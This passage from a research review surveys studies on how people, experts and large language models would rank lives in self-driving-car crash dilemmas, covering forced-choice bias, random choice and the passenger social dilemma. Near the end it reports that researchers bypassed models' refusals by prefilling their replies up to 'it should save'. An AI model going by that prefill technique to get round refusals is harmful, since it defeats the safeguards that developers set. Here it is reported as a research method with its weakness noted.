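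Specialists agree most on how to govern the cars. Besides rejecting regulation by companies, specialists in the survey by Tennant and colleagues supported two demands: 88% wanted investigators to have a car's data after a collision, and 75% said that companies must always be able to explain what their cars did. About 90% of the public in both countries agreed with each demand, so a lawmaker could adopt both without taking sides between specialists and the public.

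The specialists split on more detailed questions about driving. Between 35% and 45% took each side on whether quick-reacting cars should drive closer to other vehicles, and on whether pedestrians would get used to cars they can't communicate with. Developers and other specialists gave noticeably different answers only occasionally, so occupation does not explain most of the disagreement.

Specialists are also divided over whether a machine should make life-and-death decisions at all. *'That's just weird'* (Milford, Elger and Shaw, 2025) draws on 46 interviews. Some specialists objected that a car has no gut feelings, emotions or intuition, while others preferred to let it decide. Milford, Elger and Shaw call for far more work to unify specialists' ethical opinions. Agreement would make a regulator's job easier, but it would be better evidence if specialists reached it through argument rather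 than by all taking the same training course.

Experts disagree about whom a car should hit, so the advice a government gets depends on which experts it asks. Many of the engineers would have the car minimise deaths, and most philosophers favour switching the trolley to save five people at the expense of one, but the German commission would not let a car sacrifice one person for several. The engineers who refused to send the car onto the pavement agreed more with the commission, and with the average respondent in Sweden, than with many of their colleagues.

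## Do people still rank lives when a survey lets them decline?

Most of the evidence that the public wants cars to rank people comes from questions that respondents could not decline. The Moral Machine and the German driving simulator both used forced choice, which offers two outcomes and no way to reject both or ask for equal treatment. A respondent who thinks a car should ignore age still has to sacrifice either a child or a pensioner, and the researchers count that answer as a preference. Critics therefore suspect that the design produced some of the reported preferences.

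### Adding a third answer

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested this by letting some people decline to choose. They surveyed 2,352 people in the US and the UK, whose age, gender and ethnicity roughly matched the national populations. Each question dealt with only one attribute from the Moral Machine. In the question about age, about half could choose only between killing children to save elderly people and killing elderly people to save children. The others could also choose to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally".

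In a second survey, of 843 Americans, the third answer was the less comforting statement that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) gives the detailed figures for age and numbers from both surveys.

| Preference | Chose it when forced | Chose it when they could decline | Chose equal treatment | Chose equal treatment, second survey |
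|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women over men | 87.7% | 2.1% at most | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Children over elderly people | 96.1% | 22.2% | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| More lives over fewer | 99.6% | 60.0% | 39.7% | 17.9% |

Forced answers about gender are especially misleading. Nearly nine people in ten saved the women when they had to choose, but almost nobody did when they could decline to choose. When the groups differ only in gender, even a very slight preference is enough to determine a forced choice. The Moral Machine's figure for women was only about 55%, probably because its visitors could choose based on other differences between the groups.

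On age, the third answer reduced the number of people who took a side but hardly changed which side they took. In the first survey, 98% of those who still ranked the two groups favoured the children (22.2 / (22.2 + 0.5)).

Bigman and Gray also consider race, which the Moral Machine left out. If visitors had been forced to choose between black and white pedestrians, their combined answers might have revealed a racial bias. Nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars, and Bigman and Gray think the same reasoning applies to age, gender and status. The comparison works well for gender and status but is less persuasive for age, because many people would openly defend saving a child first, and 22% of the participants did so even when they could decline to rank lives.

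In a third survey, 993 Americans chose which of two self-driving cars should be allowed on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk. The other also considered personal features, including age, gender and status, and 89.9% of participants rejected it. But because the question grouped these features together, someone who wanted cars to protect children but objected to them considering gender might also have rejected the second car.

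### The Moral Machine team's reply

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object to the wording of the first survey in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), published in the same issue of *Nature*. Only two of the three answers mentioned killing. They suggest that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the third policy just as accurately, and that fewer people would choose it. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair add that some participants may have assumed nobody would die if they chose equal treatment.

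The second survey supports this objection. On half of the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first survey. Bigman and Gray understate this change when they describe lawfulness, where 53.1% of participants now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law, as the only substantial difference. The new wording may not explain the whole drop, since the second survey used a convenience sample of Americans from Mechanical Turk, but a result that changes this much is not a firm measure of what people want.

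Awad and colleagues also argue that Moral Machine visitors could have ignored age. Every dilemma varied at least two attributes, so a visitor could have looked only at the number of people, for example, or at who was crossing legally. If millions had done this, the AMCE for age would have been close to 0, but it was 0.49. This is a good answer to the objection that the design created the preference. But it doesn't show that most visitors held the preference, because an AMCE of 0.49 is compatible with about half of them ignoring age.

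The reply also includes new data from a page that visitors could open after their 13 dilemmas. The page had nine sliders, one for each attribute. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and placing it in the middle meant treating them equally. Each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's preference, based on their answers to the dilemmas. The data come from the 585,531 visitors who moved at least one slider, more than 99% of those who saw the page.

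The final slider settings still clearly favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For gender, fitness, pedestrians and staying on course, the most common setting was equal treatment. Only on status did visitors' slider settings clearly contradict their answers to the dilemmas. They had tended to save executives over homeless people, but when they could state a policy, the most common choice was to treat the two equally. Awad and colleagues accept that these visitors would probably be unhappy if a car acted on the bias in their earlier answers.

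The sliders are weaker evidence on age than the size of the sample suggests. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair point out that people like to appear consistent, so a visitor who saw a slider near the baby may have been reluctant to contradict the choices that had put it there. Even so, many visitors moved it closer to the middle. The midpoint also had no label, so visitors who wanted equal treatment had to work out that the middle meant that. Awad and colleagues checked their results using only the people who had moved each slider and found the same pattern, which rules out inattention as the explanation but not a wish to be consistent.

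They leave open whether the two methods measure the same stable preferences in different ways or whether people's preferences are fragmented and inconsistent. On age, the second looks more likely.

### Outrage and random choice

A respondent may object to a car that deliberately selects its victims, whoever they are. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) discusses 2021 experiments by the psychologists Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara. Participants were morally outraged by cars programmed to kill members of a particular group, such as the young or the elderly, even if it was not the group they favoured. Cars that killed at random outraged them less. Awad and colleagues predict a backlash when a self-driving car first sacrifices children, but how angry people are may depend on whether the car was programmed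 to choose those victims.

Random choice has a cost when the groups differ in size. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, asked 389 Americans about an empty self-driving car that must kill either one pedestrian on one pavement or two on the other. It could also let a random draw decide, with a 50% chance of each outcome. About 68% chose to kill the one, and 31% chose the draw. The expected number of deaths is

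1, if the car always kills the lone pedestrian
0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, if it chooses at random.

Almost a third of participants therefore accepted, on average, one extra death in every two such crashes. Their choice gave each of the three pedestrians a 50% chance of survival, whereas the lone pedestrian would otherwise have had none.

Bodenschatz and colleagues also tested whether people would do this when someone would lose real money. In a German laboratory, students earned an average of €8.70 for a tedious task. Some of them then had to cancel the pay of either one person or two others, or let a computer choose at random. When the loss was real, 46% of 50 participants randomised, compared with 35% of the 52 who made the same choice hypothetically. The researchers conclude that randomising appeals more when the consequences are real, but an 11-point gap between such small groups could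 easily be due to chance.

The students knew they would learn the result of the draw, so they couldn't have randomised to avoid knowing whom they had harmed. They might still have done it to avoid responsibility. To examine this, Bodenschatz and colleagues asked 72 other students to divide 100 points for morality among people who had made each choice. Half gave the most points to the person who had randomised, and 46% to the person who had harmed only one. Many students therefore saw randomising as moral, although this doesn't prove that the deciders randomised for that reason.

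A survey gave 372 Americans a Covid-19 case in which an algorithm could send a specialist to only one of two patients. One was 50 years old with a 75% chance of survival, and the other was 59 with an 85% chance. Just over half of respondents wanted the algorithm to choose at random, while 32% wanted it to choose the older patient and 17% the younger. So people don't always favour the younger person, though here the age gap was small and the older patient was more likely to survive.

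*Equal Chances or Fewer Victims?* (Matros, Bilen and Matros, 2026) reports three experiments on crashes in which a car can save either one life or many. Participants supported giving passengers and pedestrians equal chances of survival, and this support persisted when the framing changed and other probabilities were offered. The result is harder to reconcile than Bigman and Gray's surveys with the strong preference for saving more lives found in the Moral Machine. Part of the reason may be that the experiments set passengers against pedestrians, and people can think that neither group should have automatic priority.

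### Why ignoring personal features does not tell a car what to do

By 2025, Bigman had come to agree that "equal treatment" was too vague an answer to offer people. He, Paulo and Kirchmair argue that most participants want impartiality, meaning that the potential victims' personal features do not influence the decision. This definition, which comes from the philosopher Bernard Gert, only rules out personal features as grounds for choosing, so a car still needs a decision rule.

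Suppose a car is heading for a woman and could swerve into a man. An impartial car would not decide by gender, but it could still kill either of them. The table shows what a car would do under some impartial decision rules in this case and two others.

| Decision rule | One woman ahead, one man to the side | Three people ahead, one to the side | Mother and child ahead, and a swerve saves only one of them |
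|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on course | The woman dies | Three people die | Both die |
| Choose at random among all options | Each has a 50% chance of dying | Three people or one, with equal chances | The mother, the child or both, with equal chances |
| Minimise deaths | No answer | One person dies | One person dies, but the rule doesn't say which |
| Minimise deaths, then choose at random | Each has a 50% chance of dying | One person dies | The mother or the child, with equal chances |

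Staying on course in the first case kills the woman because of where she is, so it is impartial. Many people would hesitate to call it equal treatment, because she has no chance of survival and the man is in no danger. Choosing at random gives them equal chances, but in the third case it may kill two people when the car could have saved one. The combined rule in the last row avoids this by first removing every option that kills more people than necessary.

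An impartial rule can also affect some groups more than others. If elderly people take longer to cross the road, they will more often be in front of a car, and a fleet that always stays on course will kill more of them even though the rule ignores age. A government that wanted to treat the old and the young equally would have to consider the rule's effects over many crashes.

Paulo and colleagues tested this distinction in November 2023 by asking 102 people, recruited through the survey website Prolific, to program a self-driving car with faulty brakes. In three dilemmas, the car had to kill a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, or a man or a woman. Each dilemma came in three versions with three possible answers. Two answers always named a victim, and the third was inaction, random choice or alternation, depending on the version. Under alternation, the car kills one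 kind of person in one crash and the other kind in the next. Everyone judged all nine versions in random order.

Overall, participants chose the impartial answer 68% of the time. They did so in 90% of the gender dilemmas, 74% of the status dilemmas and only 41% of the age dilemmas. In the other 59%, they preferred to save the child.

More participants chose the impartial answer when it meant inaction (76%) than when it meant random choice (67%) or alternation (61%). Earlier research had mostly treated randomising as the natural alternative to ranking people, so the popularity of inaction is the most useful new result. Paulo and colleagues think inaction appeals to people because it involves no deliberate decision to kill anyone.

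This is compatible with the Moral Machine's finding that visitors barely cared whether the car swerved. Someone may think that staying on course matters much less than saving a child or a larger group, and still use it to settle a case in which nothing else should count. Inaction is also the easiest of the three rules to program. Alternation would require the fleet to record who died last time, which may be one reason it was the least popular.

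The experiment shares one limitation with earlier ones. Paulo and colleagues define impartiality strictly, so that no difference between people may count. Under a looser definition, a decision is impartial if it considers only morally relevant differences, so someone could impartially save a doctor over a criminal because doctors do more good. It would then be hard to decide which differences are relevant. Jaywalking is the most likely candidate, because the pedestrian may have caused the danger herself, and Paulo and colleagues call for research on such cases.

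### Certain deaths and perfect recognition

Adding a third answer does not address the other common objection to these surveys, which is that they describe an impossible car. It recognises everyone in front of it and predicts exactly who will die on each path, and no path merely injures someone. According to Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, critics think this undermines the answers because people learn their moral intuitions in ordinary life, where outcomes are uncertain and context matters. Their reactions may therefore be unreliable in a scenario that removes both.

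The best defence of unrealistic scenarios is to compare answers to similar cases. If respondents save a child but would not save an adult in exactly the same position, age must explain the difference, because both scenes are equally unrealistic. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair think this defence could work for the Moral Machine, perhaps with minor changes to its design, but they regard the wider dispute about thought experiments as unresolved.

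The defence supports the claim that people care about age, but not that they want a car to act on its estimate of someone's age. Suppose a car's software can tell a child from a small adult nine times out of ten. If the car has to hit one of the two and is programmed to spare the child, it will kill the child in one crash out of ten, sometimes after steering towards her. A respondent who would save the child in a cartoon could reasonably reject this rule for real traffic, where staying on course would at least not depend on the car's estimate.

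People seem to become more cautious when outcomes are uncertain. In experiments Meder and colleagues published in 2019, participants preferred that a self-driving car stay in its lane and brake hard by default, whether or not this would produce the best result in that situation. This agrees with the later finding that inaction is the most popular impartial rule.

What people know about self-driving cars can also change their answers. In November 2021, researchers presented 406 people online with crash dilemmas that mentioned no personal features and allowed "no preference" as an answer. Participants chose it in 19% of cases. They then read descriptions of self-driving cars based on real data and rated how likely they would be to use each one. Crash statistics made them less willing, and comparisons with human drivers made them more willing again. Everyone saw the descriptions in the same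 order, which may explain some of the change. The ratings also didn't measure views on whom a car should hit. Still, if a few facts can change people's willingness to use a car, learning what it can actually do may also change their views on its crash rules.

### Where the public and the experts still disagree

The apparent disagreement over gender almost disappears when people can decline to choose. In three surveys, between 90% and 98% of answers were against using gender, which Rule 9 of the German guidelines also rejects. On status, 85% of answers in Bigman and Gray's second survey and 74% in the 2025 experiment were impartial, and responses on the Moral Machine's own sliders followed the same pattern. Researchers have studied fitness less, but 89% of participants in Bigman and Gray's second survey wanted the car to ignore it. Most of these respondents would agree with a government that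 banned all three distinctions.

Whether age should matter remains disputed. Support for ignoring it was 77% when the answer was worded as equal treatment, 61% when it mentioned killing, and 41% when it specified what the car would do. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the wording explains much of the difference between their result and the earlier ones. People may support equal treatment in principle but like it less once they see that it can mean running over a child. The samples also differed, and with only 102 participants, the 41% figure has a margin of error of up to ten points, so the true share could be about half but is unlikely to be as high as 61%.

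Forced-choice surveys exaggerate how many people would disagree with a ban on using age. Bigman and Gray found that 96% of people saved the children when forced to choose, but between 22% and 59% did when they could decline. Hardly anyone in either survey wanted to save the elderly person instead. Some who declined may have been giving the answer they thought respectable, but a law has to be defended in public, so the views people will openly endorse still matter.

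Offering a third answer does less to narrow the disagreement between the public and the German commission over whether the number of lives should count. A majority still preferred to save more lives in both of Bigman and Gray's surveys and in the American car dilemma with the random draw. However, the results from Matros and colleagues suggest that this majority is less certain to hold when the choice is between passengers and pedestrians.

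It is also unclear whether people outside Western countries would decline to rank lives as often. Bigman and Gray acknowledge that preferences may vary across cultures, but they surveyed only Americans and Britons, and Bodenschatz and colleagues studied only Germans and Americans. People all over the world used the sliders, but Awad and colleagues reported the answers for all countries together. Under forced choice, the preference for the young was strongest in the Southern cluster. Those countries may have the most people who insist on that preference, or just the most who lean that way when they have to choose.

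## Do people accept for themselves the rule they want for everyone?

Most of the surveys so far asked people to judge crashes that happened to somebody else, and the Swedish survey told them to answer as impartial spectators. But someone who buys a self-driving car will ride in it, and she may not want it to follow the crash rule she supports for everyone else.

### Approving of a car and buying it

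Bonnefon and colleagues looked for this gap in six online surveys in 2015, with 1,928 American participants in total. They compared a harm-minimising car, which kills its passenger if that saves more people on the road, with a protective car, which saves its passenger whatever happens to others.

In the first survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to kill its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second survey, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose to about the level of the first survey as the number of pedestrians increased. Participants who imagined a relative in the car with them approved less, though their average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale.

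People answered differently when asked about buying a car or passing a law. All answers below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Should cars protect the passenger at all costs (0) or minimise casualties (100)? | Median 85 |
| How likely are you to buy a protective car? | Median 50 |
| How likely are you to buy a harm-minimising car that would sacrifice you and a relative? | Median 19 |
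| Should the law make cars sacrifice a passenger to save ten people? | Average about 40 |
| How likely are you to buy a self-driving car if there is no such law? | Median 59 |
| How likely are you to buy one if there is? | Median 21 |

The fourth survey shows that participants accepted a car sacrificing one person to save ten, but objected to being that person. They divided 100 points among several crash programs, first by how moral each program was, then by how much they wanted it in other people's cars, and finally by how likely they were to buy it. A program that swerved into one pedestrian to save ten people scored well on all three. A program that killed its own passenger to save ten got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but only 33 for how likely participants were to buy it.

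Participants were more willing to have a law force this sacrifice on a car than on a human driver, but the average rating for cars was still below the midpoint of the scale. That suggests more opposition than support, although we can't tell from an average how many people were on each side.

### How everyone can end up worse off

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. In such a dilemma, each person does better by choosing one option, whatever the others choose, but if everyone chooses it, they all do worse than they could have.

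Suppose four neighbours each own a self-driving car and walk the same streets. A harm-minimising car adds 2 in a million to its owner's yearly risk of death, because it might sacrifice her. A protective car adds nothing to its owner's risk, but it adds 1 in a million to the risk of each of the other three. The table shows one neighbour's yearly risk, in chances per million.

| Other neighbours with protective cars | Her risk with a harm-minimising car | Her risk with a protective car |
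|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |

In every row, the protective car lowers her risk by 2. The other three face the same choice, so all four buy protective cars and each has a risk of 3. If they had all bought harm-minimising cars, each would have a risk of 2. None of them can fix this alone, because the first to switch would raise her own risk from 3 to 5.

A law that required harm-minimising cars would bring everyone's risk down to 2. Laws like this are the usual solution to a social dilemma, and Bonnefon and colleagues compare this one to compulsory vaccination for schoolchildren. But they warn that it could cause more deaths than it prevents if it puts people off buying self-driving cars.

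An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose that human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country, and that self-driving cars of either kind would prevent 900 of those deaths. (Bonnefon and colleagues cite an estimate that self-driving cars could eliminate up to 90% of accidents.) Suppose also that the harm-minimising rule would save 5 more people a year. If the law delays the switch to self-driving cars by one year, 900 more people die, and the rule would take 900 / 5 = 180 years to save that many.

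The warning is logically sound, but how much it matters depends on how long the delay would be. The evidence for any delay is what people said in 2015 about a product that did not exist. Ten years later, nobody had been able to compare those answers with real purchases. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) notes that Waymo was running driverless taxis in San Francisco by 2024, but fully autonomous cars were still not available to buy.

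### Passengers, pedestrians and observers

Passengers and pedestrians, like buyers, have something to lose. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) randomly assigned Germans to imagine themselves as the passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. In each scene, a car on a single-lane road cannot stop and must hit either an obstacle, which kills everyone on board, or the people on the road. Participants had 15 seconds to decide what the car should do, and could not choose equal treatment.

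In two experiments, the car had one passenger and there were one, two, five or ten pedestrians. In two others, there was one pedestrian and up to ten passengers. Mayer and colleagues ran each version first on a mostly student sample and then on an older online panel, with 312 to 388 people each time.

People favoured their own side in all four experiments. Those who imagined being pedestrians were the most willing to sacrifice the passengers, and those who imagined being passengers were the least willing. This difference remained even at ten lives against one. But all three groups became more willing to save the larger number as it grew. Most "passengers" would give up their own life for a group of pedestrians, and most "pedestrians" would do the same for several passengers.

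Observers of the German scenes mostly protected a lone pedestrian from a car with one passenger, but they preferred to save the larger number when the car had two or more passengers. The average Swedish participant protected the pedestrian until there were four. In the German scenes the pedestrian was already on the road ahead of the car, whereas the Swedish pedestrians were safe until the car turned towards them. That may account for much of the difference, although the samples and instructions also differed.

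Some participants may have chosen self-sacrifice because it sounds noble. To check, Mayer and colleagues asked another 1,380 people to imagine being a lone pedestrian facing a car with five passengers. When 459 of them answered directly, 41.0% wanted the car to save the pedestrian and kill the passengers. The others saw a statement of that preference next to one about their month of birth. They could reply either that they agreed with exactly one of the statements, or that they agreed with both or neither. A single reply doesn't reveal that person's preference, but the group's share of selfish answers can be calculated because the share of people born in the given months is known. For example, one statement was "I was born in November or December", which is true of 15.8% of Germans.

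share replying "both or neither" = 0.158 × s + 0.842 × (1 − s).

The estimate for s was 40.1%, almost the same as with the direct question. So about 60% accepted their own death to save five others, and they seem to have answered sincerely. However, the check covered only imaginary pedestrians, while the people who might buy a car and then regret how it is programmed are passengers. None of these experiments asked about buying.

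A regulator cannot remove the bias just by telling people to be neutral. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, which covers seven studies and more than ten thousand decisions, also found that people protect whichever side they imagine themselves on. Asking them to think as observers did not necessarily remove the bias.

### Telling people that they could be either

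Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, in *Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the surveys from 2015 exaggerated the conflict by showing people only the passenger's perspective. Car owners are also pedestrians when they aren't in their cars. In the first experiment, 300 people divided a £50,000 budget between a car that swerves, killing its passenger to save ten pedestrians, and a car that stays on course. Some read "You are the sole passenger", while others read that they could be the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians.

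Participants who saw themselves only as the passenger put about £10,000 less into the harm-minimising car than into the protective one. Those who could be either the passenger or someone outside the car put about £30,000 more into the harm-minimising car, splitting the budget roughly £40,000 to £10,000. A second experiment gave similar results. In a third, people who considered both roles were also more willing to buy and ride in the harm-minimising car.

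The effect is large, but it doesn't show that the social dilemma goes away. A buyer knows she will be the passenger in her own car. The cars that might hit her when she is on foot belong to other people, and her purchase doesn't change how they behave. In the example of the four neighbours, considering both roles would show her that everyone is better off if all the cars minimise harm, but she could still cut her own risk by 2 by choosing a protective one. The "passenger or pedestrian" question therefore suits a law better than a purchase, because a law covers both the cars she rides in and the cars she meets. Martin and colleagues did not ask about a law, so it would be worth repeating the 2015 questions about regulation with their wording.

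### How much does the crash rule matter to a buyer?

Both sets of experiments drew attention to the crash rule by describing little else about the car. A real buyer would also compare prices and safety records. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice*, included these in a choice experiment with 1,032 Korean respondents. The cars differed in five ways:

- whether the car protects the driver or the pedestrian
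- who is responsible for an accident
- the yearly probability of an accident
- whether the algorithm is personalised
- the price

Whom the car protects had no significant effect on its appeal. People were substantially more willing to accept a car when an accident was less likely, and when the manufacturer or software developer was liable instead of the driver.

This could mean that few buyers care about the crash rule, or that some want to protect drivers and others pedestrians, so their preferences cancel out. Some evidence supports the second explanation, since men, city dwellers and people on lower incomes were more likely to prefer cars that protect the driver. Either way, the average Korean respondent did not insist on such a car, which is hard to reconcile with the fall from 59 to 21 in the American survey.

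Gill (2021) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*. In that study, 1,006 Americans divided 100 points among ten problems according to how important it was to solve each one before they would adopt a self-driving car. Whether to harm the passenger or the pedestrian came first with 13.8 points, ahead of bad weather with 12.1 and liability for harm with 9.6. Gill argues that this is because a fatal choice arouses dread, and people who feel dread pay little attention to how unlikely the event is.

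The two results conflict less than they seem to. If people had considered all the problems equally important, each would have received 10 points, so the dilemma's lead was modest. Gill also asked people to rate a problem they had just read about, and few would call a life-and-death question unimportant. The Koreans had to give something up to get the crash rule they wanted, which is closer to what a buyer does. Their result is therefore probably the better guide to sales, at least in South Korea, although neither study involved real money.

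### Small risks in everyday traffic

In all of these dilemmas, somebody is certain to die. In December 2021, researchers instead asked a representative sample of 1,807 German adults about ordinary traffic. Each participant saw a self-driving car between two other vehicles and moved it left or right to where they thought it should drive. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone in both vehicles involved. The risk of hitting either vehicle grew as the car moved closer to it, and the total risk was lowest in the middle.

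On average, participants moved the self-driving car away from the vehicle with more people in it and towards the one with fewer. They did this about as much when they imagined riding in the car as when it was empty, although leaving the middle raised their own risk. They seem to have understood this, since 92% of the 108 people in a follow-up survey correctly said the middle was safest for the car. Participants may also have given cyclists slightly more room than a car with one person in it, but that difference could be due to chance.

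Some invented numbers show what they were trading. Suppose that the participant rides alone, with five people in the car on her left and one in the car on her right. In the middle, she has a 1 in a million chance of hitting each. Moving right halves the first chance and doubles the second. Per million trips,

middle: her own risk = 1 + 1 = 2, expected deaths = 1 × 6 + 1 × 2 = 8
further right: her own risk = 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, expected deaths = 0.5 × 6 + 2 × 2 = 7.

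She takes on an extra risk of 1 in 2 million, and expected deaths fall by 1 per million trips. It is much easier to be generous when the risk is this small than when death is certain, just as more people would enter a burning building to save a child if they had a good chance of getting out.

*Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) supports this explanation. In its experiments, Americans programmed a car to hit either a wall, which endangered them as the driver, or five pedestrians. The chance of serious injury or death on each side varied from 10% to 90%. Participants were more willing to choose the wall when their own risk was low and when the pedestrians' risk was high. They also chose it more often when the other drivers in the game, who were actually simulated by a computer script, tended to do so. If real buyers behave the same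 way, a law that binds everyone might meet less resistance than the 2015 answers suggest, because nobody would have to make the sacrifice alone.

The German survey leaves part of the social dilemma untested. It asked where the car should drive, which is a question about what is right. The Americans in 2015 also gave generous answers to such questions, but their answers changed when they thought about buying. The German survey does suggest that imagining oneself in the car matters much less for small risks than for the certain deaths that Mayer and colleagues described. The German researchers want to repeat the test with participants who lose real money when "their" car crashes.

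### Which public should a regulator ask?

The same person can answer differently as a citizen, as a car buyer and as someone the cars put at risk, so a regulator who asks what "the public" prefers has to match the question to the decision. To set a rule for every car, it makes sense to ask people as citizens who could be inside the car or in front of it. To predict how a rule would affect sales, it is better to ask them as buyers and show them prices and accident rates.

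Sales figures would provide little information about pedestrians and cyclists, who can't protect themselves by refusing to buy a car. Letting owners choose their own crash settings has the same problem. Taxi passengers are in between, since they can refuse a ride but a company buys the car.

If the Korean results hold elsewhere, a regulator could increase sales of self-driving cars more by settling who is liable and requiring a low accident rate than by promising passengers that their car will always prioritize their safety.

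## Does the pattern hold for machines other than cars?

People already ask computer programs who should get help first. Many of these programs are large language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. A model's answers come from this training, not from a crash rule that someone wrote, so a regulator has to test the model to learn how it chooses. Researchers have run such tests using Moral Machine dilemmas and, more recently, cases involving robots and kidney transplants.

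### Putting crash dilemmas to a language model

Researchers first turn the pictures into words. In an example from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a car with failed brakes can stay on course and kill a large man, a male executive, a male doctor and a boy, or swerve and kill their female counterparts. The model has to reply "Case 1" or "Case 2". From thousands of these replies, researchers calculate an AMCE for each attribute, as they do for people.

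In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, Ahmad and Takemoto gave between 5,000 and 50,000 dilemmas to each of 52 models, mostly versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Gemma from 2023 and 2024. They measured each model's distance from the human averages with the same formula as for the country clusters, but used the AMCEs themselves instead of z-scores.

The median distance from the human averages for the companies' closed models was 0.9. A model that differed from people by 0.3 on each of the nine attributes would have the same distance, √(9 × 0.3²) = 0.9. A gap of 0.3 in an AMCE means the model spares one side 15 percentage points more or less often than people do. A January 2024 version of GPT-4 came closest to the human averages, with a distance of 0.6.

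| Preference | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 | 0.9 |
| More lives over fewer | just under 0.6 | above 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Legal crossers over jaywalkers | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fit over large | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Most of these answers show the same preferences as people's, but stronger, except on age. GPT-4o's AMCE for sparing the young was 0.2, and later versions of GPT-3.5 were close to 0, compared with 0.49 for people. The distance formula counts this difference as an error, but Rule 9 of the German guidelines forbids any distinction by age, so on this point the later versions of GPT-3.5 were closer to the German commission than to the public.

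The formula also penalises consistency. A program that always saved the larger group would have an AMCE of 1. To match people's lower figure, it would have to save the smaller group about one time in five. People's figure is lower partly because they disagree with one another, so a car that matched it would reproduce their disagreement as erratic behaviour.

Updates could change the answers drastically. Early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had an AMCE of −0.7 for pedestrians over passengers, which means they spared the pedestrians about 15% of the time. A later version had an AMCE of +0.7 and spared them about 85% of the time. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had a distance of 0.8, and its successor, Llama 3.1, had 1.6. If a manufacturer relied on such a model, a routine update could reverse the car's crash rule without anyone deciding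 to change it.

These models are now old. The newest large test with car dilemmas is by Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, and covers 75 model configurations. It came out in January, and 95% of its models date from 2024 or 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models people were using by the end of 2026. Larger models were closer to the human averages, but the improvement was slow:

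distance ∝ (number of parameters)^−0.10.

A model with ten times as many parameters has a distance from people about 21% smaller (10^−0.10 = 0.79). Halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Models that work through a problem before answering were also closer to people, especially among smaller models. After Takemoto adjusted for size and reasoning, newer models were no closer than older ones.

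Like the original experiment, these tests describe deaths as certain. Xu, Sengar and colleagues (2025), in *Where is morality on wheels?*, instead gave five models 13,122 dilemmas in which passengers had a 20% to 60% risk of dying and pedestrians a 40% to 80% risk. Six passengers at 20% risk means 1.2 expected deaths and two pedestrians at 80% means 1.6, so saving the smaller group can prevent more expected deaths. Even when deaths were uncertain, age and gender affected GPT-4's choices, as did the number of expected deaths.

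### Languages and assigned identities

The same model can give different answers in different languages. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) translated 460 dilemmas into 107 languages and gave them to 19 models, with the two options in both orders. The dilemmas covered species, number, age, gender, fitness and status. The researchers compared the percentage of choices in which models and people spared each side, instead of comparing AMCEs.

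Only three models, all versions of Llama 3 or 3.1, had a distance from human preferences below 0.6. A distance of 0.6 represents a wider gap here than in the other study, where GPT-4 scored 0.6. If spread evenly, it amounts to about 24 percentage points on each of six attributes here, compared with about 10 points on each of nine there. The model furthest from people, GPT-4o mini, tended to spare the same side every time. This may be partly because Jin and colleagues used a setting that makes a model give its most likely answer, which can make a slight lean look like an absolute rule.

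Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters was the best match overall, with a distance of 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. Models did about as well in languages with few speakers as in widely spoken ones, which is mildly encouraging.

Many models also refused to answer some questions. GPT-3 refused about 12% of the time and newer models refused much more often, usually on sensitive subjects such as gender, though they readily answered questions about pets and the number of lives. People who could decline to rank lives behaved similarly. Jin and colleagues got round most refusals by writing the start of the model's reply, up to the words "it should save". This forces a choice, so it has the same weakness as forced-choice surveys of people.

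Kim and colleagues tested whether a model's answers change when it is told to play a particular kind of person. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 10,000 dilemmas and 14 identities, such as a man or "a very religious person". Real conservatives and progressives had answered almost alike, but GPT-4o's answers as a conservative and as a progressive were 0.48 apart on the nine-attribute distance, by far its largest gap between opposite identities. It favoured people of higher status as a conservative and people of lower status as a progressive.

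A researcher who used GPT-4o to simulate a survey would therefore have reported a political divide over crash rules that the human data do not contain. A government that replaced a public consultation with a cheap simulated one would run the same risk.

### Robots that decide whom to help first

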